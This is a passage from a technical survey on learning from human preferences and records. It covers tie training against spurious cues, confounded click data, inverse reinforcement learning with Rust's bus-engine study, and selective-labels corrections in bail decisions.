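| Choices only, all four tasks | 53% | 87% | 83% | 59% |
| Reasons as an extra prediction target | 81% | 97% | 95% | 83% |
| Reasons with the split reward | 96% | 100% | 100% | 98% |

Pooling the tasks helped even without reasons, because the combined data showed both large red cubes and large blue ones, which no single task did. Adding reasons let the model make much better use of this variety. Reasons might do little without it, because in a single task where the larger cube is always red, the network could satisfy the training rule by placing redness along the direction for "larger".

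The gains were smaller when the models received exact positions and other readings instead of images, and on the pulling task the method scored 86%, below the 91% for choices alone. The method still helped when only some choices had reasons. In a two-task version with such readings, accuracy at picking up the cube was 82% when every choice had a reason, 78% when only a quarter did, and 60% without reasons.

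Hwang and colleagues have so far worked only in simulation, where a program that knew the true reward supplied all the choices and reasons. The reasons in the cube experiment were always correct. Real people may leave out what influenced them or not know it. Somebody drawn to a long answer may sincerely call it "more thorough", and the method would then reward length as if it were thoroughness. Tests with reasons from real people would show how often this happens.

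### Training on ties

Developers who already suspect that a particular cue is misleading a model can train against it. Moya, Semendinger and colleagues add ties to the training data, which are pairs of equally good answers that differ in that cue, and randomly label one answer in each pair as preferred. If the cue is length, longer answers win half of these pairs, so a model that rewards length predicts the labels badly. The ties don't affect the weight the model gives to real quality, because quality doesn't differ within a pair.

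In the simplified theory, with misleading features that vary equally in every direction, the weight on them shrinks to at most this fraction of its original size:

αv / (αv + (1 − α)t)

Here α is the share of ordinary pairs in the data, v is how much the misleading features vary in those pairs, and t is how much they vary in the ties. If a quarter of the pairs are ties and t is five times v, the fraction is 0.75/(0.75 + 1.25), or 37.5%.

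Researchers tested the idea on a language model that recommended one of two invented hotels. Price, distance and rating determined which hotel was better. Irrelevant details, such as lobby size and the age of the building, correlated with quality in the training data. The model trained with DPO chose the better hotel 92% of the time on data like the training data, 74% when the correlation was removed, and 64% when it was reversed. Training with ties gave 92%, 83% and 87%.

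*Selective Tie Learning*, which shares three of its four authors with the earlier work, presents a method for choosing which ties to add to the training data. A model learns nothing from a tie if it already scores both answers equally, so the researchers train a model on the ordinary pairs, use it to score a pool of ties, and keep those with the largest gap between the two scores. They then train a new model from scratch on the ordinary pairs and the selected ties.

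They used 5,000 ordinary pairs and a pool of 2,000 ties for each of two tasks, the emoji test and a harder version of the hotel test. Accuracy after the misleading pattern reversed was:

| Ties added | Hotels | Emojis |
|---|---|---|
| 500 chosen at random | 74.6% | 59.3% |
| 500 with the largest score gaps | 92.1% | 68.4% |
| All 2,000 | 95.3% | 75.5% |

Without ties, the hotel model scored 30.5%. Selecting ties mainly saves computation, because every method trains on the same ties when it uses the full pool. A single run with Qwen3 4B, a larger model from another developer, showed the same advantage for selected ties.

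In the emoji test, adding all the ties lowered accuracy on data with the original pattern from 96.1% to 92.6%, because the model stopped relying on a cue that worked there. On data with random emojis, accuracy rose from 71% to 84%. A developer who judged the method by ordinary held-out accuracy would reject it.

Accuracy can also overstate how much the ties reduce a model's sensitivity to emojis. When the researchers added the ties to a model that had already finished ordinary training, its accuracy with random emojis rose to 82%, but the average squared gap between its scores for equally good answers also rose, from 20.7 to 24.7. In the model trained with ties from the start, the gap fell to 0.7.

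The method requires developers to know which feature is misleading and to change it without changing the quality of the answer. Deleting emojis is easy, but shortening an answer without losing anything useful is harder, and neither study tests it. Someone also has to judge that the two answers are equally good. In a discussion under the post *tie training can make dpo rlhf trained ais generalize better*, one of the researchers agreed that ties can't correct errors in the measure used to construct them. If even careful reviewers are impressed by a confident tone, they will call a confident wrong answer and a hesitant right one a tie.

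Ties taken from ordinary data may do harm. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties*, found that adding tied pairs to standard DPO made models worse at translation and summarisation. They avoided this decline by replacing the Bradley-Terry formula with ones that allow a tie as a third outcome. Their ties were not built to isolate a misleading feature, so the result doesn't contradict the hotel and emoji tests, but it suggests that ties need to be constructed carefully.

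Instead of labelling ties by coin flip, *Style-Debiased DPO* (2026) always marks as preferred the answer whose style the ordinary pairs favour less. It then weights the ties so that preferred and rejected answers have the same style on average when training begins. This cancels the bias more directly, but developers have to know which style the ordinary pairs favour.

### Learning from clicks and votes

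Companies also record what people do with a text, such as clicking, voting or buying. These records are much cheaper than paid comparisons and reflect real behaviour. But nobody assigned the texts to readers at random, so all three of Kobalczyk and van der Schaar's assumptions need checking.

Suppose a news site wants a language model to write headlines that people click. Its editors put 80% of sensational headlines in the top slot of the page and 20% of plain ones. Readers click 10% of headlines in the top slot and 2% of those lower down, whatever the wording. The records then show:

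P(click | sensational) = 0.8 × 10% + 0.2 × 2% = 8.4%

P(click | plain) = 0.2 × 10% + 0.8 × 2% = 3.6%

A model trained on these figures learns that sensational wording more than doubles the clicks, even though it has no effect. If the site recorded the slot, developers can compare headlines within each slot, and the difference disappears. Otherwise, the slot is a hidden confounder. If editors had put every sensational headline at the top and every plain one below, recording the slot wouldn't help, because the two kinds of headline would not overlap in any slot.

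Lin, Ben-Michael and Morency made the general argument in *Optimizing Language Models for Human Preferences is a Causal Inference Problem* (2024). They proposed reweighting the records to correct for which texts people saw, and a doubly robust version that adds a model of the outcome as a second safeguard. Such corrections still require the confounders to have been recorded. When they can't be recorded, developers can randomise some of what people see or look for an instrumental variable.

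Reward models already learn from votes. The Stanford Human Preferences dataset pairs answers from the discussion site Reddit and treats the one with more votes as preferred. Older answers have had longer to collect votes, so the dataset's creators kept only pairs in which the more popular answer was also the newer one. This removes the advantage of extra time but not other confounders, such as early votes that push an answer up the page and so attract more votes.

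*Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models* (Wu and Choudhury, 2025) used this dataset to transfer preferences from English to Korean, Thai and Chinese. The method trains a rival network to measure the distance between the features of English and translated texts, and trains the reward model to reduce it. Average accuracy in the new languages rose from 62.1% to 66.1%. The test counted a prediction as correct if it matched the Reddit votes, so a reward model that had learned what makes an answer visible rather than what makes it good would also have scored well.

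## Inferring an expert's goals from choices

A reward model trained on comparisons scores finished answers or recordings. An expert's choices may have effects that arrive much later, so a single action reveals little about what the expert wants. A manager who buys an expensive engine presumably dislikes the bill but wants the later benefits. Inverse reinforcement learning looks for a reward that explains a whole sequence of such choices. Economists have studied the same problem since the 1980s under the name dynamic discrete choice.

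A reward is worth inferring because, unlike a cloned policy, it might still apply in circumstances the expert never faced. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of Denmark, which has long taxed new cars heavily. The tax had varied too little for economists to estimate the effect of a lower one directly from past data, so they inferred drivers' preferences from their choices under the high tax and then predicted their choices under other rates. The largest published application of inverse reinforcement learning that Rawat and Rust know of is in Google Maps. Its developers fitted a reward with 360 million parameters to 110 million trips and improved the quality of suggested routes by 16–24%.

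### When to replace a bus engine

Harold Zurcher ran maintenance for the bus company in Madison, Wisconsin. Each month he could keep a bus's engine or replace it for about $8,000. Rust (1987), in *Optimal Replacement of GMC Bus Engines*, obtained about ten years of records on 162 buses, used those for 104, and asked what costs would make Zurcher's decisions the best available. Some of those costs, such as the goodwill lost when a bus breaks down, don't appear in the company's accounts. Rust's method reversed the usual approach in operations research, which is to start from the costs and calculate the best replacement rule.

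Replacing an engine cost about 25% more in the newer buses than in those from 1975, yet Zurcher did it 57,600 miles earlier on average. Rust inferred from this that the newer buses' running costs rise faster with mileage.

If Zurcher had looked only at mileage, his best rule would have been to replace every engine of a given type at the same reading. The actual readings at replacement ranged from 82,400 to 387,300 miles. Rust concluded that Zurcher also used information missing from the records, and represented it as a random amount added to the payoff of each option, drawn independently each month. A fault that Zurcher knew about for half a year would violate that independence, much as the lasting cost changes did in the airline example.

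With a convenient distribution for the random additions, the probability of choosing action a in situation s follows the softmax rule:

π(a | s) = exp(Q(s, a)/σ) / Σ_b exp(Q(s, b)/σ)

Q(s, a) is the long-run value of taking action a, the sum runs over every available action b, and σ is the scale of the random additions. When σ is tiny, the expert nearly always takes the best action, and when it is huge, all actions become equally likely. With two options, no future rewards to consider and σ equal to 1, the rule is the Bradley-Terry formula.

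The long-run value combines what happens now with what follows:

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + β Σ_s′ p(s′ | s, a) V(s′)

V(s) = σ log Σ_b exp(Q(s, b)/σ)

Here r(s, a) is the immediate reward, p(s′ | s, a) is the chance that the next situation is s′, and β is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much next month counts relative to this one. V(s) is the value of being in situation s before the random additions are known. The two lines together form the smoothed Bellman equation. The ordinary version sets V(s) to the largest Q(s, b), while the smoothed version sets it slightly higher because the random additions sometimes make another action better.

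In the bus study, s is the mileage and a is the choice to keep or replace the engine. Rust's method starts with a guess at the unknown costs, solves the equations for V, calculates how probable Zurcher's recorded decisions would be under that guess, and adjusts the guess to make them more probable. Each guess required solving for 90 values and took about four minutes on an IBM PC.

Rust also tested whether Zurcher looked ahead at all, and concluded that the data "clearly reject" a discount factor (β) of 0 in favour of 0.9999. Ferrall (2021), in *Was Harold Zurcher Myopic After All?*, notes that this conclusion rested on a p-value of 0.053. Ferrall redid the analysis and found two types of error, and correcting them raised the p-value to 0.078. This means that a manager who ignored the future would produce evidence at least this strong against a β of 0 about 8% of the time. Ten years of records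 therefore gave only moderate evidence that Zurcher looked ahead.

Machine learning researchers derived the same equations from different assumptions. In maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning, the expert has no hidden information but receives a bonus for varying its choices. Kang (2026) proves in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL* that the two models predict identical behaviour for any reward when their scales match. One therefore can't tell from records of behaviour which explanation of the variation is right.

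### Two goals behind the same behaviour

Consider a simpler manager whose engine is either new or worn. A new engine runs for a month and is then worn. With a worn engine, the manager can keep it, in which case it stays worn, or replace it and start the next month with a new one. Let β be 0.9 and σ be 1, and suppose the manager replaces worn engines 80% of the time. Both of these rewards fit:

| Event | Goal A | Goal B |
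|---|---|---|
| Running a new engine for a month | 4 | 0 |
| Keeping a worn engine | −1.6 | −1.6 |
| Replacing a worn engine | −3.8 | −0.2 |

Under goal A, the manager values a month with a new engine and dislikes paying for it. Under goal B, the manager gets nothing from new engines but would rather replace a worn one than keep it. Solving the equations gives a new engine a long-run value of 4 under goal A and 0 under goal B, and a worn one a value of about 0 under both. For a worn engine:

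Goal A: Q(replace) = −3.8 + 0.9 × 4 = −0.2 and Q(keep) = −1.6 + 0.9 × 0 = −1.6

Goal B: Q(replace) = −0.2 + 0.9 × 0 = −0.2 and Q(keep) = −1.6 + 0.9 × 0 = −1.6

The long-run values are the same, so both goals predict replacement 80% of the time, and a century of records wouldn't tell them apart.

Now the city pools its buses and hands each manager a random one every month. Replacing an engine no longer affects which engine the manager gets next, so only the immediate rewards matter. Under goal A, replacing costs 3.8 and keeping costs 1.6, and the manager replaces only 10% of worn engines. Under goal B, the manager still replaces 80%. A program that had inferred goal B from a manager with goal A would have fitted every past decision perfectly, but would now replace engines that the manager would keep.

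The same construction works for any reward. Choose a number Φ(s) for each situation and set:

r′(s, a) = r(s, a) + Φ(s) − β Σ_s′ p(s′ | s, a) Φ(s′)

The expert gains Φ on reaching a situation, but its discounted value was already subtracted from the reward for the previous action, so the ranking of actions doesn't change. Goal B is goal A with Φ equal to −4 for a new engine and 0 for a worn one. Kang credits Magnac and Thesmar with proving in 2002 that, given β and the transition probabilities p, this family contains every reward that fits the expert's choices. The cancellation depends on p, so it fails when the city pools the buses and p changes.

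Rawat and Rust point out that one reward in the family, log π(a | s), reproduces any expert's behaviour exactly. It amounts to the claim that experts like doing whatever they do. Goal B is this reward, since log 0.8 is about −0.2 and log 0.2 is about −1.6. They also warn that a self-driving car may drive well in a city but badly in the countryside if its inferred reward mixes drivers' preferences with the city's traffic patterns.

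### What it takes to settle the reward

Econometricians usually fix the reward of one reference action in every situation. Kang sets out why this is enough. The softmax rule turns choice frequencies into differences in long-run value:

log π(a | s) − log π(b | s) = Q(s, a) − Q(s, b), with σ = 1

If the reward for a reference action b is known, the Bellman equation has a single solution for V. The remaining rewards then follow by subtraction. In the bus study, replacement is the natural reference because the price of an engine is known independently of the observed choices.

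Kang calls this a normalisation and not a restriction, while Rawat and Rust call it "far from innocuous". Both descriptions are fair, because the model can still fit any softmax behaviour, but the chosen number matters once the environment changes. An analyst who correctly values keeping a worn engine at −1.6, but wrongly assumes that a month with a new one is worth 0, will infer goal B and will be unable to detect the mistake from the fit.

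Some reference actions are easier to defend than others. Lee, Sudhir and Wang studied readers who buy serial fiction chapter by chapter, and assumed that a reader who quits gets nothing further from the story. Rawat and Rust cite this work and an earlier study by Todd and Wolpin as cases where a model fitted to the control group of a field experiment accurately predicted the treated group's behavior. Such tests are the best available check on a reference action, but they require an experiment.

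Watching the same expert in a second environment can replace the assumption. In the example, pooling the buses lowers the log-odds of replacement from 1.4 to −2.2. This drop of 3.6 is 0.9 times the extra value of starting a month with a new engine. That value must therefore be 4, which rules out goal B. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch proved in 2021 that observing an expert in two environments with sufficiently different transitions determines the reward up to a constant. The method requires that the expert's goals stay the same in both environments and that the analyst knows how each one works. If the environments are nearly alike, limited data still leaves a large error.

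Another option is to restrict what the reward can depend on. Adversarial inverse reinforcement learning trains a classifier to tell the expert's behaviour apart from the learner's, and splits the classifier's score into a reward and a separate term, Φ. Rawat and Rust describe a test on a simulated four-legged robot that lost the use of two legs. The robot learned to crawl using the reward from this method, while a related method without the split failed completely.

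Kang shows that the split recovers the true reward only if the reward depends on the situation and not the action, each action always has the same result in a given situation, the situations are suitably connected, and training reaches its ideal end point. The condition on actions is a serious limit because it excludes ordinary goals such as not wanting to pay for an engine. Rust's study restricted the reward less severely, by assuming a formula for how costs rise with mileage, but a wrong formula can also bias the answer.

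### Questions that don't need a single answer

Some questions have the same answer under every reward in the family. Van der Laan, Bibaut and Kallus (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, prove that log π(a | s) can replace the true reward when comparing two policies in the environment where the expert worked. Switching rewards within the family changes every policy's value by the same amount, so the difference between any two policies stays the same. Starting from a worn engine, always replacing is worth about 15 more than always keeping under both goal A and goal B.

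The formula for r′ extends this to two other kinds of change. If someone withdraws one of the actions, or adds a known charge to it, all the rewards in the family still predict the same response, provided the remaining actions lead to the same situations as before. If a company knew the size of a surcharge on engines on the scale of the rewards, it could therefore predict how Zurcher would react without knowing why he replaces engines. It could not predict his reaction to an engine that wears out half as fast.

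### Experts who make mistakes

All of this assumes that experts pursue their goals well, apart from some randomness. Rust had reasons to think so in Zurcher's case, since he had more than 20 years' experience and a job to keep. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, ask what an observer can infer without that assumption. They describe a person by a reward R and a planner p, which is whatever process turns the reward into behaviour, including all the person's biases. The observer knows the resulting policy perfectly and looks for pairs that satisfy:

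p(R) = π

Any reward is consistent with an expert's observed choices, because some planner (a rule for turning a reward into behaviour) would produce those choices from it. For example, a chess grandmaster's moves fit a player who wants to win and chooses well, but they also fit a player who wants to lose and chooses moves that work against that goal. In general, if a planner p and a reward R fit the behaviour, so do the opposite reward, −R, and a planner that reverses the sign of its reward before applying p. If an observer makes no further assumptions, then for any policy they adopt on the expert's behalf, some possible reward makes that policy's shortfall at least half as large as the worst possible shortfall.

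When several theories fit the evidence equally well, scientists often prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure a pair's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes it, and argue that preferring the simplest pair doesn't help here. The reversed pair needs only a few more symbols than the sensible one. Some absurd pairs, such as a person who wants nothing and acts by fixed habit, are even simpler than the sensible one, because the program only has to describe the behaviour and not human goals and biases. This part of the argument is only semi-formal, since program length depends on the programming language, and a contrived language could make the sensible pair the shortest.

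A second environment settled the choice between goals A and B because the softmax rule had already fixed the planner. It doesn't settle this choice, because the reversed pair still fits even though the observer knows what the person would do in every situation.

One reply is to model particular biases. Suppose a student resolves every morning to study but watches television every evening. A softmax model treats mistakes as random, so it will infer from this consistent pattern that the student prefers television. Evans and colleagues instead allowed for people who give too much weight to immediate rewards, and inferred the strength of this bias along with the preferences. Later work added errors that come from planning in stages. These models can recover goals that the softmax rule misses, but only if researchers have thought of the right bias.

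Researchers can also use data from tasks where they know what people want. They can learn how people plan in those tasks and apply the result to tasks where the goals are unknown, as long as people plan the same way in both. Rawat and Rust describe a study of professional tennis that uses a known goal. Servers want to win the game, so the researchers could infer how likely servers thought they were to succeed with each direction of serve. The researchers attributed the servers' poor choices to distorted beliefs.

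These replies supply an assumption that Armstrong and Mindermann say is missing, one about goals or reasoning that doesn't come from the behaviour being explained. The two note that people often agree on when someone is acting irrationally, so people must already share such assumptions. Only a very weak assumption is needed to rule out that a grandmaster is trying to lose. It is much harder to decide whether a doctor who orders many tests is overestimating a risk or is rightly cautious, and a system that learns from the doctor would need to distinguish the two.

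### Flexible models and unknown choice curves

Solving Rust's equations exactly becomes impractical in large problems, because ten times as many situations can take about a thousand times as long. Newer methods use neural networks to approximate the long-run values. But a record shows only one next situation after each action, so if training penalises the squared gap between the predicted value and what followed, it counts ordinary chance as error. Kang shows that more data doesn't remove the resulting bias.

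GLADIUS, a method Kang, Yoganarasimhan and Jain published in 2025, trains a second network to estimate the part due to chance and subtracts it. Rawat and Rust report that its error provably shrinks towards zero as training steps and observations increase. The proof assumes that the networks can represent the true values. The method still needs a reference action.

van der Laan and colleagues address a different gap. Older econometric methods gave valid confidence intervals but required a simple formula for the reward, while flexible methods generally gave no valid intervals. Their estimators allow flexible models of the expert's behaviour and of the environment, then correct for the main effect of errors in those models. Under their conditions the intervals are valid in large samples and shrink with the square root of the number of recorded sequences, so four times the data halves their width.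 Among the conditions are that the softmax model holds, the discount factor is known, and the expert takes every action with some minimum probability. If the reference reward is wrong, more data produces a narrower interval around the wrong answer.

The softmax rule is itself an assumption about how rewards become choices. Kallus (2025), in *Semiparametric Preference Optimization*, drops it for comparisons between two chatbot answers. The probability of choosing answer y₁ over y₀ for prompt x becomes:

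P(y₁ preferred) = F(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₀))

F can be any curve that rises from 0 to 1, and the method works without specifying which. In the Bradley-Terry model, F is a logistic curve. If F is left unspecified, the scale of the reward can't be inferred from the choices. This isn't a problem here, because the developer separately limits how far the trained chatbot may drift from the original, and that limit sets the scale. However, the same F has to apply to every comparison, which is doubtful when groups of raters disagree strongly about some answers but not others.

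Kallus proves that three methods of this kind approach the best policy within the drift limit. The proofs assume that the model can represent that policy and that the answers are varied enough to determine its ranking. The methods differ greatly in how much data their guarantees require. In one example with a complex class of policies, halving the error bound takes about 16 times the data for a method that estimates F as it goes, and about 4,000 times for one that only ranks comparisons against each other.

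The first test used 1,000 simulated comparisons with ten possible answers, repeated 1,000 times. Direct preference optimisation, which assumes a logistic curve, did well when the curve was logistic and got worse as the curve departed from that shape. The method that estimates F did best throughout. The second test trained Qwen3 0.6B, a very small language model, on 5,000 prompts, using another model's scores in place of human judgement. The pattern was similar, but the methods that estimate F were less stable, and the steadiest of the three was a ranking method with a logistic approximation that the proof doesn't cover. Because there were only four runs, Kallus advises reading these results qualitatively.

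## Correcting for attempts that were never recorded

Rust could study Harold Zurcher's decisions because the bus company's records covered every month, including those when he did not replace an engine. Many other records have gaps, which are rarely random. A court learns whether a defendant would return for trial only if a judge releases the defendant. A bank learns whether people repay only if it lends to them, and an archive of demonstrations may hold only the attempts somebody thought worth keeping. Econometricians have studied such selected samples since the 1970s, and their corrections differ mainly in what they assume about the missing cases.

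In the formulas below, Y is the outcome of a case, Z is 1 if the record includes that outcome and 0 if it doesn't, and X stands for the features recorded for every case.

### Bounds that assume nothing

Suppose a judge releases 700 of 1,000 defendants before trial, and 105 of them miss their court date. That is 15% of those released. If the judge had released everyone, the rate would depend on the other 300, about whom nothing is known. At best all 300 would have appeared, and at worst none would. The economist Charles Manski built a general method on this reasoning:

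P(Y = 1, Z = 1) ≤ P(Y = 1) ≤ P(Y = 1, Z = 1) + P(Z = 0)

0.105 ≤ P(Y = 1) ≤ 0.105 + 0.3 = 0.405

So the rate if everyone were released lies between 10.5% and 40.5%. The width of the range equals the share of missing outcomes. The same calculation gave the range of 1.9% to 99.9% for queen sacrifices, where 98% of the outcomes were missing. Under the mild assumption that the detained defendants were, on average, no safer than the released ones, the rate with everyone released is at least 15%.

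To calculate such bounds for demonstrations, a developer has to know how many attempts are missing. The magazine that printed 40 winning queen sacrifices didn't report how many attempts it left out. If it had added that these were all the wins from 200 attempts, readers would know the success rate was exactly 20%.

Even a wide range of possible error counts can show which of two algorithms is better. Suppose the current algorithm predicts that 400 defendants with similar records will all appear in court. Judges released 360 of them, and 240 missed court. The current algorithm was wrong about those 240, while a rival that predicted everyone would miss court would have been wrong about the other 120. In the worst case for the rival, all 40 detained defendants would have appeared, raising its errors to 160. That is still 80 fewer than the current algorithm's 240, so the rival is more accurate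 whatever the 40 would have done. If judges had released only 200 of the 400 and 120 had missed court, the rival could have made anywhere from 80 to 280 errors, and the data wouldn't show which algorithm was better.

Liu, Molinari and Velez (2026) prove in *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* that checking this one worst case is enough, even when an algorithm must be accurate for two groups of people and treat them similarly. If the current algorithm fails the check, they can construct a single replacement that is more accurate for both groups and no less fair, however the missing cases would have turned out. They are still working on a version that allows for sampling error.

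### Reweighting by the chance of being kept

Inverse probability weighting gives a single number instead of a range. Let π(X) be the chance that a case with features X has a recorded outcome. Then:

P(Y = 1) = E[ZY / π(X)]

Each recorded case counts for 1/π(X) cases. Suppose the court's files show which of the 1,000 defendants had missed a court date before.

| Earlier missed dates | Defendants | Released | Missed court | Weight |
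|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 600 | 500 | 45 | 1.2 |
| At least one | 400 | 200 | 60 | 2 |

The estimate is (45 × 1.2 + 60 × 2)/1,000, or 17.4%. It is higher than the 15% among released defendants because the judge released a smaller share of the riskier group.

The formula assumes that, among people with the same recorded features, those the judge detained would have behaved like those the judge released. Jung, Feller and colleagues (2018), in *Algorithmic Decision Making in the Presence of Unmeasured Confounding*, point out that a judge also sees a defendant's demeanour, which may affect both the decision and the chance of appearing. Liu and colleagues give interviews and documents as other sources of such "soft information". The assumption is guaranteed to hold if a computer makes the decision at random, with probabilities that depend only on the recorded features.

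When the assumption is doubtful, an analyst can vary it and see how much the estimate changes, which is called sensitivity analysis. Suppose the detained defendants would have missed court 1.5 times as often as released defendants with the same record. The estimate then rises from 17.4% to 20.9%. If they would have missed court twice as often, it rises to 24.3%. Jung and colleagues developed a more flexible version, which supposes that a hidden factor influences both the judge's decision and the outcome, and uses the data to rule out some possible strengths of that influence. They tested it on synthetic data built from 165,055 real cases. They also found that an algorithm can often rank people correctly by risk even when its risk estimates are wrong. In the example, people who had missed court before remain the riskier group under all three assumptions.

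### Cases that nobody ever keeps

Reweighting also requires that π(X) is above zero for everyone. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova, 2018) notes that people arrested for murder in New Hampshire may be ineligible for release. If no judge ever releases such a defendant, the data contain no case to reweight. A very small chance of release is nearly as bad, because one released defendant with a 1% chance would count as 100 people, and a single missed court date could greatly change the estimate.

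De-Arteaga and colleagues propose filling these gaps with the experts' own judgement. They first train a model to predict the human decision, which is possible because the record includes every decision. Where the predicted chance of a recorded outcome is below a small threshold, such as 5%, they assume the experts were right and enter the experts' prediction as the outcome. They then use reweighting for the remaining cases.

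The same reasoning would have helped with the asthma rule in the pneumonia records, because the model would have treated the doctors' consistent use of intensive care as a sign that they considered asthma patients high-risk.

The researchers tried the method on records from a child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, using the first call about each of 47,305 children. Staff decide which calls to investigate, and for the rest the county does not learn whether the child later goes into care. On the real data, the method made no difference to overall accuracy, probably because staff were rarely near-certain that a call needed no investigation. In a partly artificial version of the data, where staff confidently and correctly dismissed many calls, a model trained only on investigated calls gave some of the dismissed ones high risk scores, an error that tests on the investigated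 calls could not reveal.

The method's weakness is that it assumes consistent experts are correct. If every judge detains a certain kind of defendant because of a shared prejudice, the method records the prejudice in the data as fact. The check against the filled-in outcomes would not expose the mistake.

### Heckman's correction

Reweighting breaks down when unrecorded information affects both what is kept and how it turned out. James Heckman's 1979 correction allows for such information, at the price of two other assumptions. It describes selection with one equation and the outcome with another, and assumes that the unrecorded influences on the two follow a joint bell curve. Among the kept cases, the average outcome is then:

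E[Y | X, kept] = βX + k × λ(c), where λ(c) = φ(c)/Φ(c)

Here βX is the average outcome for features X if every case were kept. Φ(c) is the chance that a case is kept, given by the area under the bell curve up to c, and φ(c) is the height of the curve at c. The term λ is close to zero when nearly everything is kept and grows as selection becomes stricter. The number k measures how strongly the hidden reasons for keeping a case are associated with a good outcome. An analyst estimates each case's chance of being kept, calculates λ from it, and adds λ to an ordinary regression as one more variable.

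Suppose two reviewers sort robot demonstrations for an archive, and a computer assigns the attempts between them at random. One keeps 90% and the other keeps 50%. The kept attempts average 62 points for the first reviewer and 68 for the second. The bell curve gives λ = 0.2 for the first and 0.8 for the second, so:

62 = average of all attempts + 0.2k

68 = average of all attempts + 0.8k

Subtracting the first line from the second gives k = 10, so the average of all attempts is 60. The archive overstates performance by 2 points in one half and 8 in the other.

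This works because the choice of reviewer affects which attempts survive but not how well the robot did. Without such a variable, the data provide little basis for the correction. If a single reviewer kept attempts according to their length, λ would be a curve that depends on length alone. Length may also affect the score directly, and the regression could separate the two effects only by the bend in the curve, which comes from the bell-curve assumption and not from the data. The choice of reviewer wouldn't help either if one reviewer received harder tasks, because the gap between 62 and 68 would then partly reflect difficulty.

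To use the correction, a developer needs a log of who reviewed each attempt and how many attempts each reviewer discarded. The scores of the discarded attempts aren't necessary.

### Strict and lenient judges

Bail decisions in the United States have this kind of variation because many courts assign cases to judges more or less at random. Over 60% of the US population lives in places where judges use risk assessment tools, according to *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025). Testing whether such a tool decides better than a judge is hard because of what researchers call the selective labels problem. *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* (D'Amour, 2025) explains that the data for the evaluation come from the decision system that the tool is supposed to improve. If the tool would release someone whom the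 judge jailed, nobody knows what that person would have done after release.

Suppose a second, more lenient judge receives another 1,000 defendants at random and releases 900, of whom 200 miss court. If all 1,000 had been released, between 20% and 30% would have missed court. The two judges' defendants are alike apart from chance, so this range also applies to the strict judge's cases. The reweighted estimate of 17.4% falls below it. If the gap persisted over many more cases, it would show that the strict judge used information missing from the files, and that the people that judge detained were roughly 1.4 to 2.8 times as likely to miss court as released people with the same record.

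The lenient judge's cases also allow a fair contest between the strict judge and an algorithm:

1. Start with the 900 defendants whom the lenient judge released. All their outcomes are known.
2. Let the algorithm detain the 200 it considers riskiest. Suppose 110 of them had in fact missed court.
3. Compare the remaining 700 with the 700 whom the strict judge released. The algorithm's group has 90 missed dates and the judge's has 105.

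Both now release 700 of 1,000 similar defendants, and nobody had to guess an outcome. But the lenient judge detained the first 100 defendants, perhaps using information that the algorithm lacks, so the result shows how the algorithm performs after a lenient judge's decisions, not on its own.

Kleinberg and colleagues used this variation in their 2018 study *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, which Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) review in *Man and Machine*. They trained an algorithm on New York City bail cases and simulated letting it decide. It could cut crime by up to 24.7% with no more people in jail, or cut jailing by up to 41.9% with no more crime. "Crime" here mostly means failing to appear in court. Judges released defendants with a predicted risk of 75% almost as often as those with a risk of 48%. Stricter judges drew their extra detainees from the whole range of risk instead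 of just detaining the next-riskiest people. Judges also seemed to give too much weight to the current charge, releasing high-risk people who faced a minor charge.

One result was that a behavioural clone, a model trained only to predict the judges' decisions, would have reduced crime more than the judges did. The clone reproduces what judges usually do with a given kind of case, without their inconsistency from one case to the next. At least in this setting, the judges seem to have lost more through inconsistency than the clone lost by lacking information they had.

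### Objections to the bail results

The full simulation needs outcomes for defendants whom even the most lenient judges jailed, and random assignment can't supply them. Kleinberg and colleagues tried a range of assumptions about these defendants. *Confronting Label Indeterminacy in Automated Bail Decisions* (2026) compared five methods of filling in missing bail outcomes and noted that all such methods depend on unverifiable assumptions.

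Judges may also care about things the algorithm's target leaves out, such as whether a defendant would lose their job if jailed. An algorithm can then look better than judges only because its designers score it on a narrower goal. Kleinberg and colleagues reduced this problem by choosing a setting where the law required judges to consider only the risk of flight or rearrest. The algorithm's gains also remained when they checked for concerns about employment and marriage.

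Later work has been less favourable to replacing judges entirely with an algorithm. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe Rambachan's reanalysis of the same data, which made weaker assumptions about what judges want. It found that at least 20% of judges made systematic mistakes in predicting risk. Letting an algorithm make only the decisions where such mistakes occurred was a clear improvement, but letting it make all the decisions was an improvement only under some views of how to weigh crime against detention.

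The choice of algorithm matters too. Ben-Michael and colleagues studied the Public Safety Assessment, a simple points score based on nine factors, and found that its recommendations misclassified more people than judges did and were needlessly harsh. The earlier result concerned a far more complex model, so the two findings don't conflict. The first randomised field trial tested the same simple tool in 1,891 cases. Judges who saw its recommendations followed them 70% of the time, but their error rates did not differ significantly from those of judges who decided without it. This trial of advice doesn't refute the simulations, which assumed that the algorithm's decision is final. But it does suggest that the simulated gains poorly predict what courts would gain by buying the software.

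The unrecorded information can be useful. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) developed methods for judging whether people who override an algorithm are using private knowledge or making mistakes. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that a minority of the 62 judges in the sample did better than the algorithm. Those judges seemed to respond to aggravating circumstances in the case reports, while the judges who did worse jailed people for having an out-of-state address, which predicts little.

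Researchers can also use random assignment to estimate averages. The strict judge's releases produced 10.5 missed dates per 100 defendants, and the lenient judge's produced 20. A straight line through these two points reaches about 25 when everyone is released, though the true relationship may not be linear. In *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Bail Decisions*, Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2020) used the assignment of judges to estimate average risk separately for white and Black defendants in New York City. They concluded that two-thirds of the racial gap in release rates came from the judges' decisions rather than from differences in risk.

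### Two chances to be right

Reweighting needs the correct chance of being kept. An analyst could instead train a model m(X) to predict the outcome and apply it to everyone, which works only if the predictions are correct. Doubly robust estimation combines the two:

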